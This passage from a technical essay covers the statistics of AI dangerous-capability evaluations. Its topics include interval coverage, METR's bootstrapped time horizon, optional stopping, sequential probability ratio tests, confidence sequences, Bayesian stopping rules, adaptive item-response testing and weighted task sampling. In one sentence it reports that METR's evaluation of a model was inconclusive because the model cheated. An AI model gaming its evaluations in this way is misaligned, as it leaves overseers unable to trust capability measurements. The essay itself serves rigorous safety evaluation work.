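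With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent interval covered the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should have.

An average over all success rates also hides larger failures at low rates, which matter most for showing that a capability is absent. If a model's true rate is 2 percent, it fails all 100 attempts 13 percent of the time. The formula then gives a zero-width interval, from 0 to 0, that excludes the true rate. Intervals that lie entirely above 2 percent are rare, so coverage at that rate is about 87 percent. Bowyer and colleagues saw intervals collapse to zero width on a real benchmark with 20 questions, where other intervals extended below 0 or above 100 percent.

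They recommend Wilson intervals, which invert a normal-approximation test of each possible rate, or Bayesian intervals. Both had close to the intended coverage in the simulations. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide, but an evaluator running a clearing test might still prefer it. At a 10 percent threshold, a one-sided Wilson bound clears a model with 5 successes in 100, so, like the mid-p method, it slightly exceeds the 5 percent limit on false clearances.

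Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions, where each task had several questions and the model's success rate varied from task to task. In small samples, adjusting the standard error for the grouping didn't give correct coverage, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping did. But they generated the data from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees correct average coverage, apart from computing error. When they tried mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation. This is good evidence for typical use, but unlike inverting an exact test, it doesn't guarantee coverage at every success rate.

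For comparing two models, inverting Fisher's exact test guarantees coverage at any sample size, though the intervals are wide. The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, produced intervals that were too narrow in the experiments, much like those from the normal approximation.

### METR's time horizon

The bootstrap also produces the error bars on one of the best-known measures of AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A two-hour horizon means that such tasks typically take humans two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

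In a March post on its methods, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Paid experts attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It estimates the length of the others. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

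Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when $t=h$. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that no single family dominates the fit.

METR then computes a 95 percent interval as follows:

1. Draw families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
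2. Draw tasks in the same way within each family, and attempts within each task.
3. Fit the curve again and record the new horizon.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the horizons.

Drawing whole families is a sensible way to allow for correlation. Drawing individual attempts instead would treat six runs of one task as six separate tasks and give a much narrower interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and the interval accounts for it.

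Even so, this interval doesn't come from inverting an exact test. To test whether a model's horizon could be 40 hours, an evaluator would calculate how likely the observed results would be if it were. The bootstrap instead resamples the results METR already has, and assumes that the resamples vary as repeated evaluations would. That assumption is often reasonable with many task families and results on both sides of the horizon, but it fails badly at the extremes. If a model fails all 100 of its attempts, every resample also consists of 100 failures, so the bootstrap interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 0, while the exact upper bound is 3 percent.

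The most capable models are close to such an extreme because they solve many of the longest tasks. The table gives METR's results for three Anthropic models.

| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

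METR (2026) cited the first result in January as a reminder that the horizon is not a precise measurement. That result came from an earlier suite of 170 tasks, only 14 of them 8 hours or longer. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, the intervals for recent models became significantly tighter, but the next models soon reached the limits of the new suite. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports the interval for Opus 4.6 and explains that the model's ability was difficult to bound from above because it solved some of the hardest tasks. He also quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

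No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the intervals' upper ends of 66 and 55 hours depend on the fitted curve keeping its shape beyond the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Yet the interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than Opus 4.6's. A bootstrap interval measures how much the fitted horizon changes when the tasks are resampled, and that change can be small even when the horizon lies where the suite has no tasks to check it.

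The estimated horizon also depends partly on the shape of the curve and the mix of tasks. METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though a measure of ability shouldn't fall when performance improves. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve flatter and pushed its midpoint toward longer tasks. Removing those failures let the curve steepen, which moved the midpoint back toward shorter tasks.

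Other choices also lower the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also found that its estimates of task length are noisy, with 80 percent of individual experts' times within about a factor of three of the true value. A rough correction for that noise reduces the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25 to 40 percent. It is reassuring about the interval's practical usefulness that these alternative estimates mostly stay inside METR's wide interval, but this doesn't establish its coverage.

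An evaluator could test a horizon directly, without a logistic curve or a bootstrap. If success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, a model that succeeds more than half the time on tasks of 8 hours or longer has a horizon above 8 hours. Suppose the suite's 31 tasks of that length were a random sample and the model tried each one once. Then 21 or more successes would show at the 5 percent level that the horizon is above 8 hours. This test ignores most of the data. It also gives a confidence set with no upper bound if the model solves most of the longest tasks, because ruling out a 40-hour horizon, for example, would take tasks of 40 hours or less that the model usually fails.

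METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June was inconclusive because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's capability evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

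Longer tasks should help to set an upper bound on what the best models can do, but the open-ended tasks make the target quantity harder to define. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If a model does well at coding but fails at such tasks, its average success rate depends on how many of each kind METR includes.

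## What fails when testing stops because of the results?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the evaluator chose the number of attempts before seeing any results. In practice, results arrive one at a time, each attempt costs money, and someone is usually tracking the count. If the evaluator stops when the count looks good, or keeps going because it doesn't, the number of attempts depends on the results, which statisticians call optional stopping.

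### A second look

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 attempts and clears the model if it has 4 successes or fewer. Otherwise, the evaluator runs another 100 and clears the model if it has 12 successes or fewer across all 200, the ordinary cut-off for that many attempts. Each test is valid on its own. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent passes the first test 2.4 percent of the time and the second 3.2 percent.

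But the model now gets two chances to pass. Let $X_1$ be its successes in the first 100 attempts and $X_2$ its successes in the next 100. The probability of a false clearance is

$$P(X_1\le 4)+\sum_{k=5}^{12}P(X_1=k)\,P(X_2\le 12-k)=0.0237+0.0231=0.0468 .$$

The second look therefore doubles the risk, from 2.4 to 4.7 percent. The total stays below 5 percent only because counts are whole numbers, which left each test's own error rate below the 5 percent limit. A third look after 300 attempts, with the ordinary cut-off of 21, raises the risk to 7.2 percent. If the evaluator checks after every attempt and stops as soon as the model would pass the ordinary test, the risk is 11.5 percent within the first 100 attempts.

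With no limit on the number of looks, a false clearance is certain. Suppose evaluators look after 100 attempts, 10,000 attempts, a million, and so on. At each later look, 99 percent of the attempts are new, so the result hardly depends on the earlier ones, and a model at the threshold has an almost 5 percent chance of passing each time. The chance that it has passed at least once exceeds one half after 14 looks and reaches 99 percent after 90. Nobody could run that many attempts, but adding looks in between can only raise the chance of a false clearance.

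### Is 4 in 100 stronger evidence than 9 in 200?

Optional stopping also makes it unclear how to compute an interval. With 100 attempts fixed in advance, fewer successes are always stronger evidence of a low rate, so it is clear which results belong in the tail of a clearing test. Under the two-look plan, results can differ in both the number of attempts and the number of successes, so there is no single obvious way to rank them. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in clinical trials that can stop early.

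Four successes in 100 attempts is a lower rate than 9 in 200 (4.0 against 4.5 percent), but 9 in 200 comes from a larger sample. A model at the 10 percent threshold would have 9 or fewer successes in a fixed test of 200 attempts only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for 4 or fewer in a fixed test of 100. Which result is stronger evidence of safety depends on how one ranks the pairs of successes and attempts.

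*Accounting for Inconsistent Use of Covariate Adjustment in Group Sequential Trials* (2022) lists four orderings that trial statisticians use to rank results. Ordering by stage puts every model that passed at the first look ahead of every model that reached the second, and ranks models at the same look by their counts. Ordering by estimate compares the observed shares and ignores when testing stopped. Both orderings put 4 in 100 ahead of 9 in 200. The other two give more weight to sample size and put 9 in 200 first.

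Once the evaluator picks an ordering, Neyman's construction works again. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which the observed result and all results ranked as stronger evidence of safety have a total probability of 5 percent. The table gives this bound and the ordinary fixed-sample bound for four results of the two-look plan.

| Result | Observed share | As if the sample were fixed | Ordered by stage | Ordered by estimate |
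|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| 7 in 200 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| 9 in 200 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 12 in 200 | 6.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Ordering by stage gives nearly the same bound for 7 and 9 successes in 200, because the chance of passing at the first look already accounts for most of the 5 percent. But its bound after the first look doesn't depend on what the evaluator planned to do later, and Robertson and colleagues note that other orderings can produce a confidence set with gaps.

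Optional stopping also biases the observed share, as *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) points out for clinical trials. If a model's true rate is 5 percent, the average share reported under the two-look plan is about 4.6 percent, because an unusually low count at the first look ends the evaluation before later attempts can offset it.

### When the interval contradicts the verdict

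Trials that allow early stopping usually use stricter cut-offs than ordinary tests to keep the overall error rate within its limit. A confidence interval that ignores the early looks at the data can then be inconsistent with the trial's result.

In MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis, a reader relying on the ordinary confidence interval at the interim look would have concluded that the extract worked before the trial's own test had shown it. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) uses the trial as its worked example. At the planned interim look, 27 of 101 patients on the extract reported relief, compared with 12 of 97 on placebo. The standardised difference was 2.54, above the 1.96 that an ordinary test requires. The trial's rule required 2.797 at the interim look and 1.977 at the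 end, so the trial continued. The ordinary 95 percent interval at the interim look runs from 3.5 to 25.2 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Replacing 1.96 in the interval's formula with the trial's own cut-off removes the conflict. The resulting interval, called a repeated confidence interval, runs from −1.5 to 30.2 points at the interim look. At the final look, the standardised difference was 2.718, enough to reject, and the repeated interval runs from 3.7 to 23.7 points. There is a 95 percent probability that all the repeated intervals in a trial contain the true effect, so they remain valid even if the researchers depart from their stopping rule, whereas intervals based on an ordering do not. The drawback is that repeated intervals are wider, mostly at early looks.

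Few researchers make such adjustments. Robertson and colleagues cite a survey of 425 articles on two-stage trials without a control group, and only 2 percent of those articles reported an adjusted interval.

### The sequential probability ratio test

A plan with a few scheduled looks doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to check after every attempt. Abraham Wald developed a test for this purpose in the 1940s for industrial quality control. The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific success rates. For a threshold of 10 percent and a safe rate of 5 percent, it works like this:

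1. Choose $\alpha$, the tolerated chance of clearing a model at the threshold, and $\beta$, the tolerated chance of not clearing a model at the safe rate. Here they are 5 and 20 percent.
2. Start with $W=1$. After each failure, multiply $W$ by $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.056. After each success, multiply it by $0.05/0.10$, or one half.
3. Clear the model if $W$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha=16$.
4. Stop without clearing it if $W$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)\approx 0.21$.
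5. Otherwise, run another attempt.

$W$ is the probability of the results so far at the safe rate divided by their probability at the threshold. A model passes if its first 52 attempts all fail, and each success means it needs about 14 more attempts to pass. If three of the first 12 attempts succeed, the test ends and the model does not pass.

The fixed plan with the same error limits takes 179 attempts. The sequential test averages about 114 attempts if the true rate is 5 percent and 65 if it is 10 percent, according to Wald's approximation. The real averages are somewhat higher but still well below 179, because the test stops early when the results are lopsided. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent for their version when the capability is absent.

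These are averages, and an evaluation can by chance run past 179 attempts. If the budget runs out before the test reaches a decision, the evaluator can decline to clear the model, which can't raise the rate of false clearances.

*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains why Wald's boundaries don't strictly guarantee the two error rates. The boundaries would be exact if $W$ always landed on them, but it usually jumps past. For example, if $W$ is 0.25 and the model succeeds, $W$ drops to 0.125, well below the lower boundary. Fischer and Ramdas modify the test to avoid this overshoot. The modified test restores the guarantee, and it needed fewer attempts in their simulations. A simpler precaution is to raise the upper boundary from 16 to $1/\alpha$, which is 20.

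### Confidence sequences

The boundary of 20 comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 about the kind of betting game used to bound scores with a known maximum. If a gambler starts with \$1, plays a fair game and never goes into debt, the chance of *ever* having \$20 or more is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

To prove it, suppose that the gambler quits on first reaching \$20, or after $N$ rounds if that comes sooner. Quitting early doesn't change the average outcome of a fair game, so the gambler's average final wealth is still \$1. If a fraction $p$ of such gamblers reach \$20, they contribute at least \$20$p$ to that average. The others can't finish with less than \$0, so $p$ is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds for every $N$, so it also holds with no time limit.

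$W$ behaves like the gambler's wealth. If the true rate is 10 percent, the average factor per attempt is $0.1\times\frac12+0.9\times\frac{0.95}{0.90}=1$, so the game is fair. At higher rates the average factor is below 1, so the gambler loses money on average. An evaluator who clears the model only when $W$ reaches 20 can therefore check $W$ after every attempt, indefinitely, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false clearance.

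Repeating this for every possible rate gives a confidence sequence, a series of sets $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each attempt, such that

$$P_p\big(p\in C_n\ \text{for every } n\big)\ge 0.95\quad\text{for every } p .$$

An ordinary interval satisfies this for only one $n$, chosen in advance. To construct the sequence, let a separate gambler bet against each rate $m$ by betting that the true rate is $m/2$. After $x$ successes in $n$ attempts, that gambler's wealth is

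$$W_n(m)=\left(\frac12\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-m/2}{1-m}\right)^{n-x}.$$

The evaluator keeps every rate whose gambler has less than \$20. Wealth rises with $m$, so the set runs from 0 up to a bound with a simple formula:

$$U_n=\frac{g-1}{g-\frac12},\qquad g=\left(20\cdot 2^{x}\right)^{1/(n-x)} .$$

| Result | Upper bound, fixed sample | Upper bound, valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
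| 4 in 100 | 8.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 in 200 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 40 in 1,000 | 5.2% | 6.1% |

With this sequence, a model needs 3 or fewer successes to pass after 100 attempts, instead of 4, and 10 or fewer after 200, instead of 12. These stricter limits allow the evaluator to stop early. A model with a true success rate of 2 percent passes after about 77 attempts on average. At 5 percent, the average is about 180, the same as the fixed plan, but the model is sure to pass eventually, whereas it passes only 81 percent of the time under the fixed plan. A model at 8 percent may never pass, because its gambler tends to lose money.

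This sequence doesn't shrink all the way to the true rate. If the true rate is 4 percent, the bound levels off near 5.5 percent, because $m/2$ is a poor bet against rates close to the truth. Gamblers can fix this by dividing their first dollar among many bets. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) gives a sequence of this kind for measurements with normally distributed errors. By its formula, the sequence is 1.7 times as wide as an ordinary 95 percent interval after 100 measurements, 2.0 times after 10,000 and 2.3 times after a million. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, an interval twice as wide needs roughly four times as many to reach the same width.

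A cruder construction can give much wider intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, describes a method that divides the 5 percent chance of error among all possible looks at the results, with less for later ones. For scores between 0 and 1, its margin after 100 attempts is 26 percentage points either way, compared with 14 for the fixed-sample version. In Asiaee's experiments, betting sequences reduced the resources needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

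An evaluator whose budget runs out can recover some of the lost power. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that, when testing stops, the evaluator can multiply the boundary by a random number between 0 and 1 without exceeding the 5 percent limit. With $W$ at 12, the model would then pass 60 percent of the time. A regulator might reasonably object to deciding a safety question by a random draw.

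### How the correspondence returns

A 95 percent confidence sequence is safe at any stopping time. If the set is wrong when the evaluator stops, then at least one set in the sequence is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. This holds whatever the reason for stopping, even if nobody could have written it down beforehand. Ramdas and colleagues show that the guarantee even covers someone who looks back over the finished evaluation and picks the most favourable set.

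They also prove that, conversely, any series of sets that is safe at every possible stopping time must be a confidence sequence. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and consider the rule "stop the first time the set excludes $p$". No evaluator could follow this rule without knowing $p$, but it is still a stopping rule mathematically. Under this rule, the set at the stopping time excludes $p$ exactly when some set in the series does.

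The test-interval correspondence now holds between sequences of sets and families of sequential tests, one for each possible rate:

$$C_n=\{p_0:\text{the test of } p_0 \text{ has not rejected by attempt } n\}.$$

The sequence excludes the true rate at some point exactly when the sequential test of that rate rejects at some point, so if either has an error probability of at most 5 percent, so does the other. *Universal Inference* (2019) states both directions. The sequential test with a boundary of 20 clears a model at a 10 percent threshold on the attempt when $U_n$ first drops to 10 percent, so the verdict and the bound can't contradict each other at that point. Evaluators also don't need to rank 4 in 100 against 9 in 200, because each result has its own bound, whatever plan produced it.

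Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, contrasts this freedom with clinical designs, which control the error only if the schedule of looks is fixed in advance. An evaluator who knows there will be exactly two looks is better off with such a design, because under the two-look plan 9 or even 12 successes in 200 is low enough to clear the model.

### The Bayesian position

Many Bayesians think the problem comes from asking the wrong question. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible success rates, and update it with the results. If the true success rate is $p$, a particular sequence of $x$ successes and $n-x$ failures has probability $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$, whatever made the evaluator stop, so the updated probabilities don't depend on the reason for stopping either, which is the Stopping Rule Principle. Under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely,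 the probability that the true rate is 10 percent or more is 2.2 percent after 4 successes in 100 and 0.3 percent after 9 in 200. The second result is therefore stronger evidence of safety, whatever the evaluator had planned.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, August 2026) describes optstop, a tool that the UK AI Security Institute built on this principle. Optstop ends testing when the 97 percent credible interval for a model's average performance is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default. It also stops repeating individual questions once the model's performance on them is clear, and it can end testing when further attempts barely narrow the interval.

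Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran them all and compared the full results with those at the point where optstop would have stopped. Optstop would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the trials (59 to 84 percent for success-or-failure scores), and on average the score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

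A rule that stops testing once an interval is narrow enough stops much sooner when a model looks incapable, because intervals are narrowest near zero. In a simple version with one success rate and all rates equally likely beforehand, a 97 percent interval is less than 5 points wide after 68 straight failures, while a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs about 680 attempts to reach that width. Pilditch recognises that stopping early could miss rare successes, so when estimated performance is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target. In the simple version, this raises the number of straight failures needed from 68 to 348. None of the nine main settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5 percent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

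Frequentists reply that the Bayesian calculation gives no assurance about any particular dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating all rates as equally likely, checks after every attempt, and clears the model once the probability that its rate is at least 10 percent falls below 5 percent. A model with a true rate of exactly 10 percent then has a 12.4 percent chance of passing within 100 attempts, slightly higher than with repeated ordinary tests. If the number of attempts is unlimited, it is certain to pass.

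A Bayesian can answer that the evaluator should instead measure the share of cleared models that are dangerous. If models' true rates follow the prior, that share will be below 5 percent, whatever the stopping rule. This guarantee is useful and arguably closer to what a regulator wants, but it depends on the prior. An evaluator who tests successive versions of a model as it approaches the threshold will encounter many true rates close to 10 percent, and a prior that spreads its probability evenly up to 100 percent badly understates how common they are.

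Credible intervals can also miss the true value more often than their stated probability suggests. In Pilditch's simulations of success-or-failure scores that varied moderately between questions, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch says that optstop guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage, and warns that coverage may be worse near 0 and 100 percent. This may not matter much when comparing models on a general benchmark, but it matters a great deal when clearing a model of a dangerous capability, which usually means showing that its success rate is close to zero.

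The two schools agree more closely when the test compares two specific rates. $W$ is then what Bayesians call a Bayes factor, the amount by which the results multiply the odds in favour of the safe rate. An evaluator who clears a model only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 also gets Ville's guarantee. But an evaluator who starts out 95 percent sure that the model is safe, and clears it once 99 percent sure, needs a Bayes factor of only about 5. Ville's inequality then guarantees only that a model at the threshold has at most about a 19 percent chance of passing.

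## What fails when tasks are chosen because of the results?

Stopping early changes how many attempts a model gets, but every attempt still has the same success rate, which a confidence sequence can track. Evaluators often also use the results to choose the next task, prompt or tool. The success rate then changes from one attempt to the next even though the model stays the same, and the count of successes may no longer measure anything a decision-maker wants to know.

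### A harder task after every success

Suppose an evaluator has programming tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs to finish them. The evaluator starts with a one-hour task, doubles the length after every success and halves it after every failure. Statisticians call this an up-and-down design. Engineers used it in the 1940s to find the height from which a falling weight sets off an explosive half the time.

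After $n$ attempts with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the length has gone up by $k=S-F$ doublings. Since $S+F=n$, the observed share is

$$\frac{S}{n}=\frac12+\frac{k}{2n}.$$

After 100 attempts, a model that ends four doublings above the starting task length has succeeded 52 times, and one that ends four halvings below it has succeeded 48 times. The table compares three models whose success rates follow METR's time-horizon curve with $\beta=1$. Each model ends on tasks as long as its own horizon.

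| Time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Successes in 100 attempts | 90% interval from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4 minutes | 6% | 48 | 39–57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50 | 41–59% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 52 | 43–61% |

One hundred attempts at one-hour tasks would have separated these models easily. Under the up-and-down rule, their intervals are almost the same, and with a score threshold of 10 percent, the flagging test would flag all three. A confidence sequence doesn't help, because at best it would cover the average success rate on the tasks the model was given, and the rule keeps that average near 50 percent for any model.

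The evaluator can still use some of the data by analysing each task length separately. If every new task is drawn at random from those of the chosen length, all attempts at one-hour tasks have the same success rate, and earlier results affect only the number of such attempts. This is ordinary optional stopping, so a confidence sequence for each length is valid. But the rule may assign very few tasks of the lengths that matter. Once the four-minute model has settled, about 95 percent of its attempts are on tasks within a factor of four of its horizon, and only about one in 400 is on a one-hour task. To show that the model rarely succeeds at one-hour tasks, the evaluator has to assign them deliberately instead of relying on the rule.

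### Adaptive testing

The three models do differ in the tasks they ended up with, and an item-response model makes use of this. Psychologists developed these models for school and aptitude tests. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

Here $b$ is the task's difficulty, the ability at which the probability of success is 50%, and $a$ is its discrimination, which controls how steeply that probability rises near $b$. METR's curve is a special case in which $\theta$ is the logarithm of the horizon, $b$ is the logarithm of the task's length and $a$ is $\beta$.

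The formula lets an evaluator compare models that attempted different tasks, because 48 successes on four-minute tasks and 52 on 16-hour tasks imply very different abilities. Choosing tasks because of earlier results does no harm here, since the rule that picks the next task uses only those results and so multiplies the probability of the record by factors that don't depend on the model's ability, $\theta$. The evaluator can still calculate how likely each record would be for every possible $\theta$, and use Neyman's construction to get a confidence set for $\theta$.

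Adaptive testing chooses tasks that narrow this set quickly. The information from one attempt is $a^2P(1-P)$, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With $a=1$, a task the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information, about 25 times as much as one it solves 1 percent of the time. One hundred attempts at tasks the model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. The 90 percent interval for a time horizon then extends by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction.

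Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system of this kind called ATLAS. They estimated the properties of questions in five public benchmarks from the answers of more than 3,000 language models, using a version of the formula that also allows for lucky guesses. ATLAS then tests a new model as follows:

1. Begin with a question of middling difficulty.
2. After each answer, update the estimate of the model's ability.
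3. Calculate the information that every unused question would provide at that ability, and pick one at random from the top five.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

Ability estimates based on 41 of the 5,600 questions in the HellaSwag benchmark differed from estimates based on the full set by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

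### When the item-response model is wrong

The interval for ability is valid only if the formula fits and the task difficulties are right. If a suite labels every task with half its real length, each horizon estimate is half what it should be. With the standard error of 0.2 above, a nominal 90 percent interval then contains the true horizon in about 3 percent of evaluations. More attempts only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

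The formula also assumes that a model has the same ability on every kind of task. But a model might have an ability of 4 at attacking websites and 0 at attacking compiled programs. If each level of difficulty has equal numbers of both kinds of task, an up-and-down test settles near a difficulty of 2, where the model succeeds half the time overall. For an ability of 2, the formula predicts a 12 percent success rate on website tasks with a difficulty of 4, but the model's actual rate on those tasks is 50 percent.

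Researchers disagree about how often this matters for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may be enough, because all these models learn mainly by predicting internet text. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item-response models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the differences between models' abilities, and three factors explained 77 percent. This shows that shared training doesn't guarantee a single scale, but it is weak evidence about hacking or biology skills, because the benchmarks mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully.

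Tasks must also be independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. Correlated attempts make the standard error too small, as they do for a simple success rate. Developers of item-response benchmarks haven't always checked such assumptions. Li and colleagues calculated fit statistics for two earlier benchmarks that had reported none, and one of them fitted poorly on all five data sets.

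Adaptive testing adds another problem because it favours questions that look unusually informative, and some look that way only by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and measured them again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions' discrimination in the second half was only 28 percent of the original estimate. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so these questions carry about 8 percent of the expected information, and an interval that accounted for this would be about 3.6 times as wide. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the 28 percent to 68 percent.

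Calibration is hardest for the tasks that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If every earlier model has failed a task, their results show only that it is hard, and its estimated difficulty goes to infinity. METR avoids this by estimating difficulty from human completion times, but must then assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### Weighted draws from a fixed pool

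An evaluator can avoid modelling ability by settling for a more modest target, the average success rate over a fixed pool of $N$ tasks. Before each attempt, the evaluator gives every task $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being the next one drawn. These probabilities may depend on all the results so far. If the draw lands on task $i$, a success counts as $1/(Nq_i)$ instead of 1, and a failure counts as 0. When $p_i$ is the model's success rate on task $i$, the expected score is

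$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\frac{p_i}{Nq_i}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i .$$

The probabilities cancel, which leaves the pool average however the evaluator steered the draws.

For example, a model might always solve 10 of the 100 tasks in a pool, all attacks on websites, and never solve the rest. The pool average is then 10 percent. If a few successes lead the evaluator to draw website tasks half the time, the raw success rate rises to 50 percent. But each website task now has a 5 percent chance of being chosen on each draw, so each success counts as $1/(100\times0.05)=0.2$, and the weighted average is $0.5\times0.2$, or 10 percent.

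Weighting requires a known, positive probability for every task. An expert who picks tasks on a hunch can't state the probabilities, and no weight can make up for a task that had no chance of being drawn. Very small probabilities are valid, but they loosen the bound. If the evaluator draws website tasks only 1 percent of the time, each success on one counts as 10, and there is a 37 percent chance that no website task comes up in 100 draws. A valid interval has to allow for these rare, heavily weighted successes. After 100 failures, the betting bound is 38 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for equal probabilities.

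Hait therefore separates the target weights, which define the average to be estimated, from the sampling probabilities, which determine how often each task is drawn. If only one average matters, drawing tasks in proportion to the target weights is a strong default and makes correction weights unnecessary. Keeping a separate confidence sequence for each kind of task requires more attempts. If $J$ kinds of task are equally important and similarly variable, combining their intervals gives an interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide as one computed directly for the average, so an evaluator with five kinds of task needs about five times as many attempts for the same precision.

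Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clever draws can shorten an evaluation that stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Their method predicts from earlier models' answers how likely the new model is to solve each question. It starts from the average prediction and uses weighted results to correct it. If $\hat p_i$ is the prediction for question $i$ and the draw lands on question $j$ with result $X$, the estimate is

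$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i+\frac{X-\hat p_j}{Nq_j}.$$

The estimate's expected value is the pool average even if the predictions are bad, though good predictions make the estimate less variable. Hsu and Shekhar turned such estimates into a confidence sequence by running a betting test of every possible average. They also built a second confidence sequence from likelihood ratios.

They simulated new models on a pool of 500 questions and counted how many questions each method needed to narrow its confidence set to a chosen width. In one experiment they supplied the true success probability of every question, which no real evaluator has. Even then, the betting sequence did much worse when questions were drawn by a rule meant to speed it up than when every question was equally likely to be drawn, because the rule gave some questions a very small chance of being drawn. In another experiment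 they used predictions instead, with five simulated models whose average accuracy ranged from 16 to 94 percent. No drawing rule was best for all five models, but the betting sequence with equal probabilities was competitive for each of them.

The experiments were small, with 16 runs per simulated model in the second one, and the paper describes itself as preliminary. Its appendix also says that the algorithm used in the experiments is not in general a valid confidence sequence. The algorithm tests only a grid of possible averages, so it can leave out a true value that lies between two grid points, even if its test would have kept that value. The theory behind the method is sound, but these results are better evidence about speed than about coverage. For an evaluator with no strong reason to steer task selection, the results favour drawing tasks with equal probability.

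### Searching for the best prompt and tools

Evaluators who want to know what a skilled user could do with a model try many configurations (combinations of prompt, tools and settings). They aim to estimate the highest success rate among these configurations, since an attacker would use the best one.

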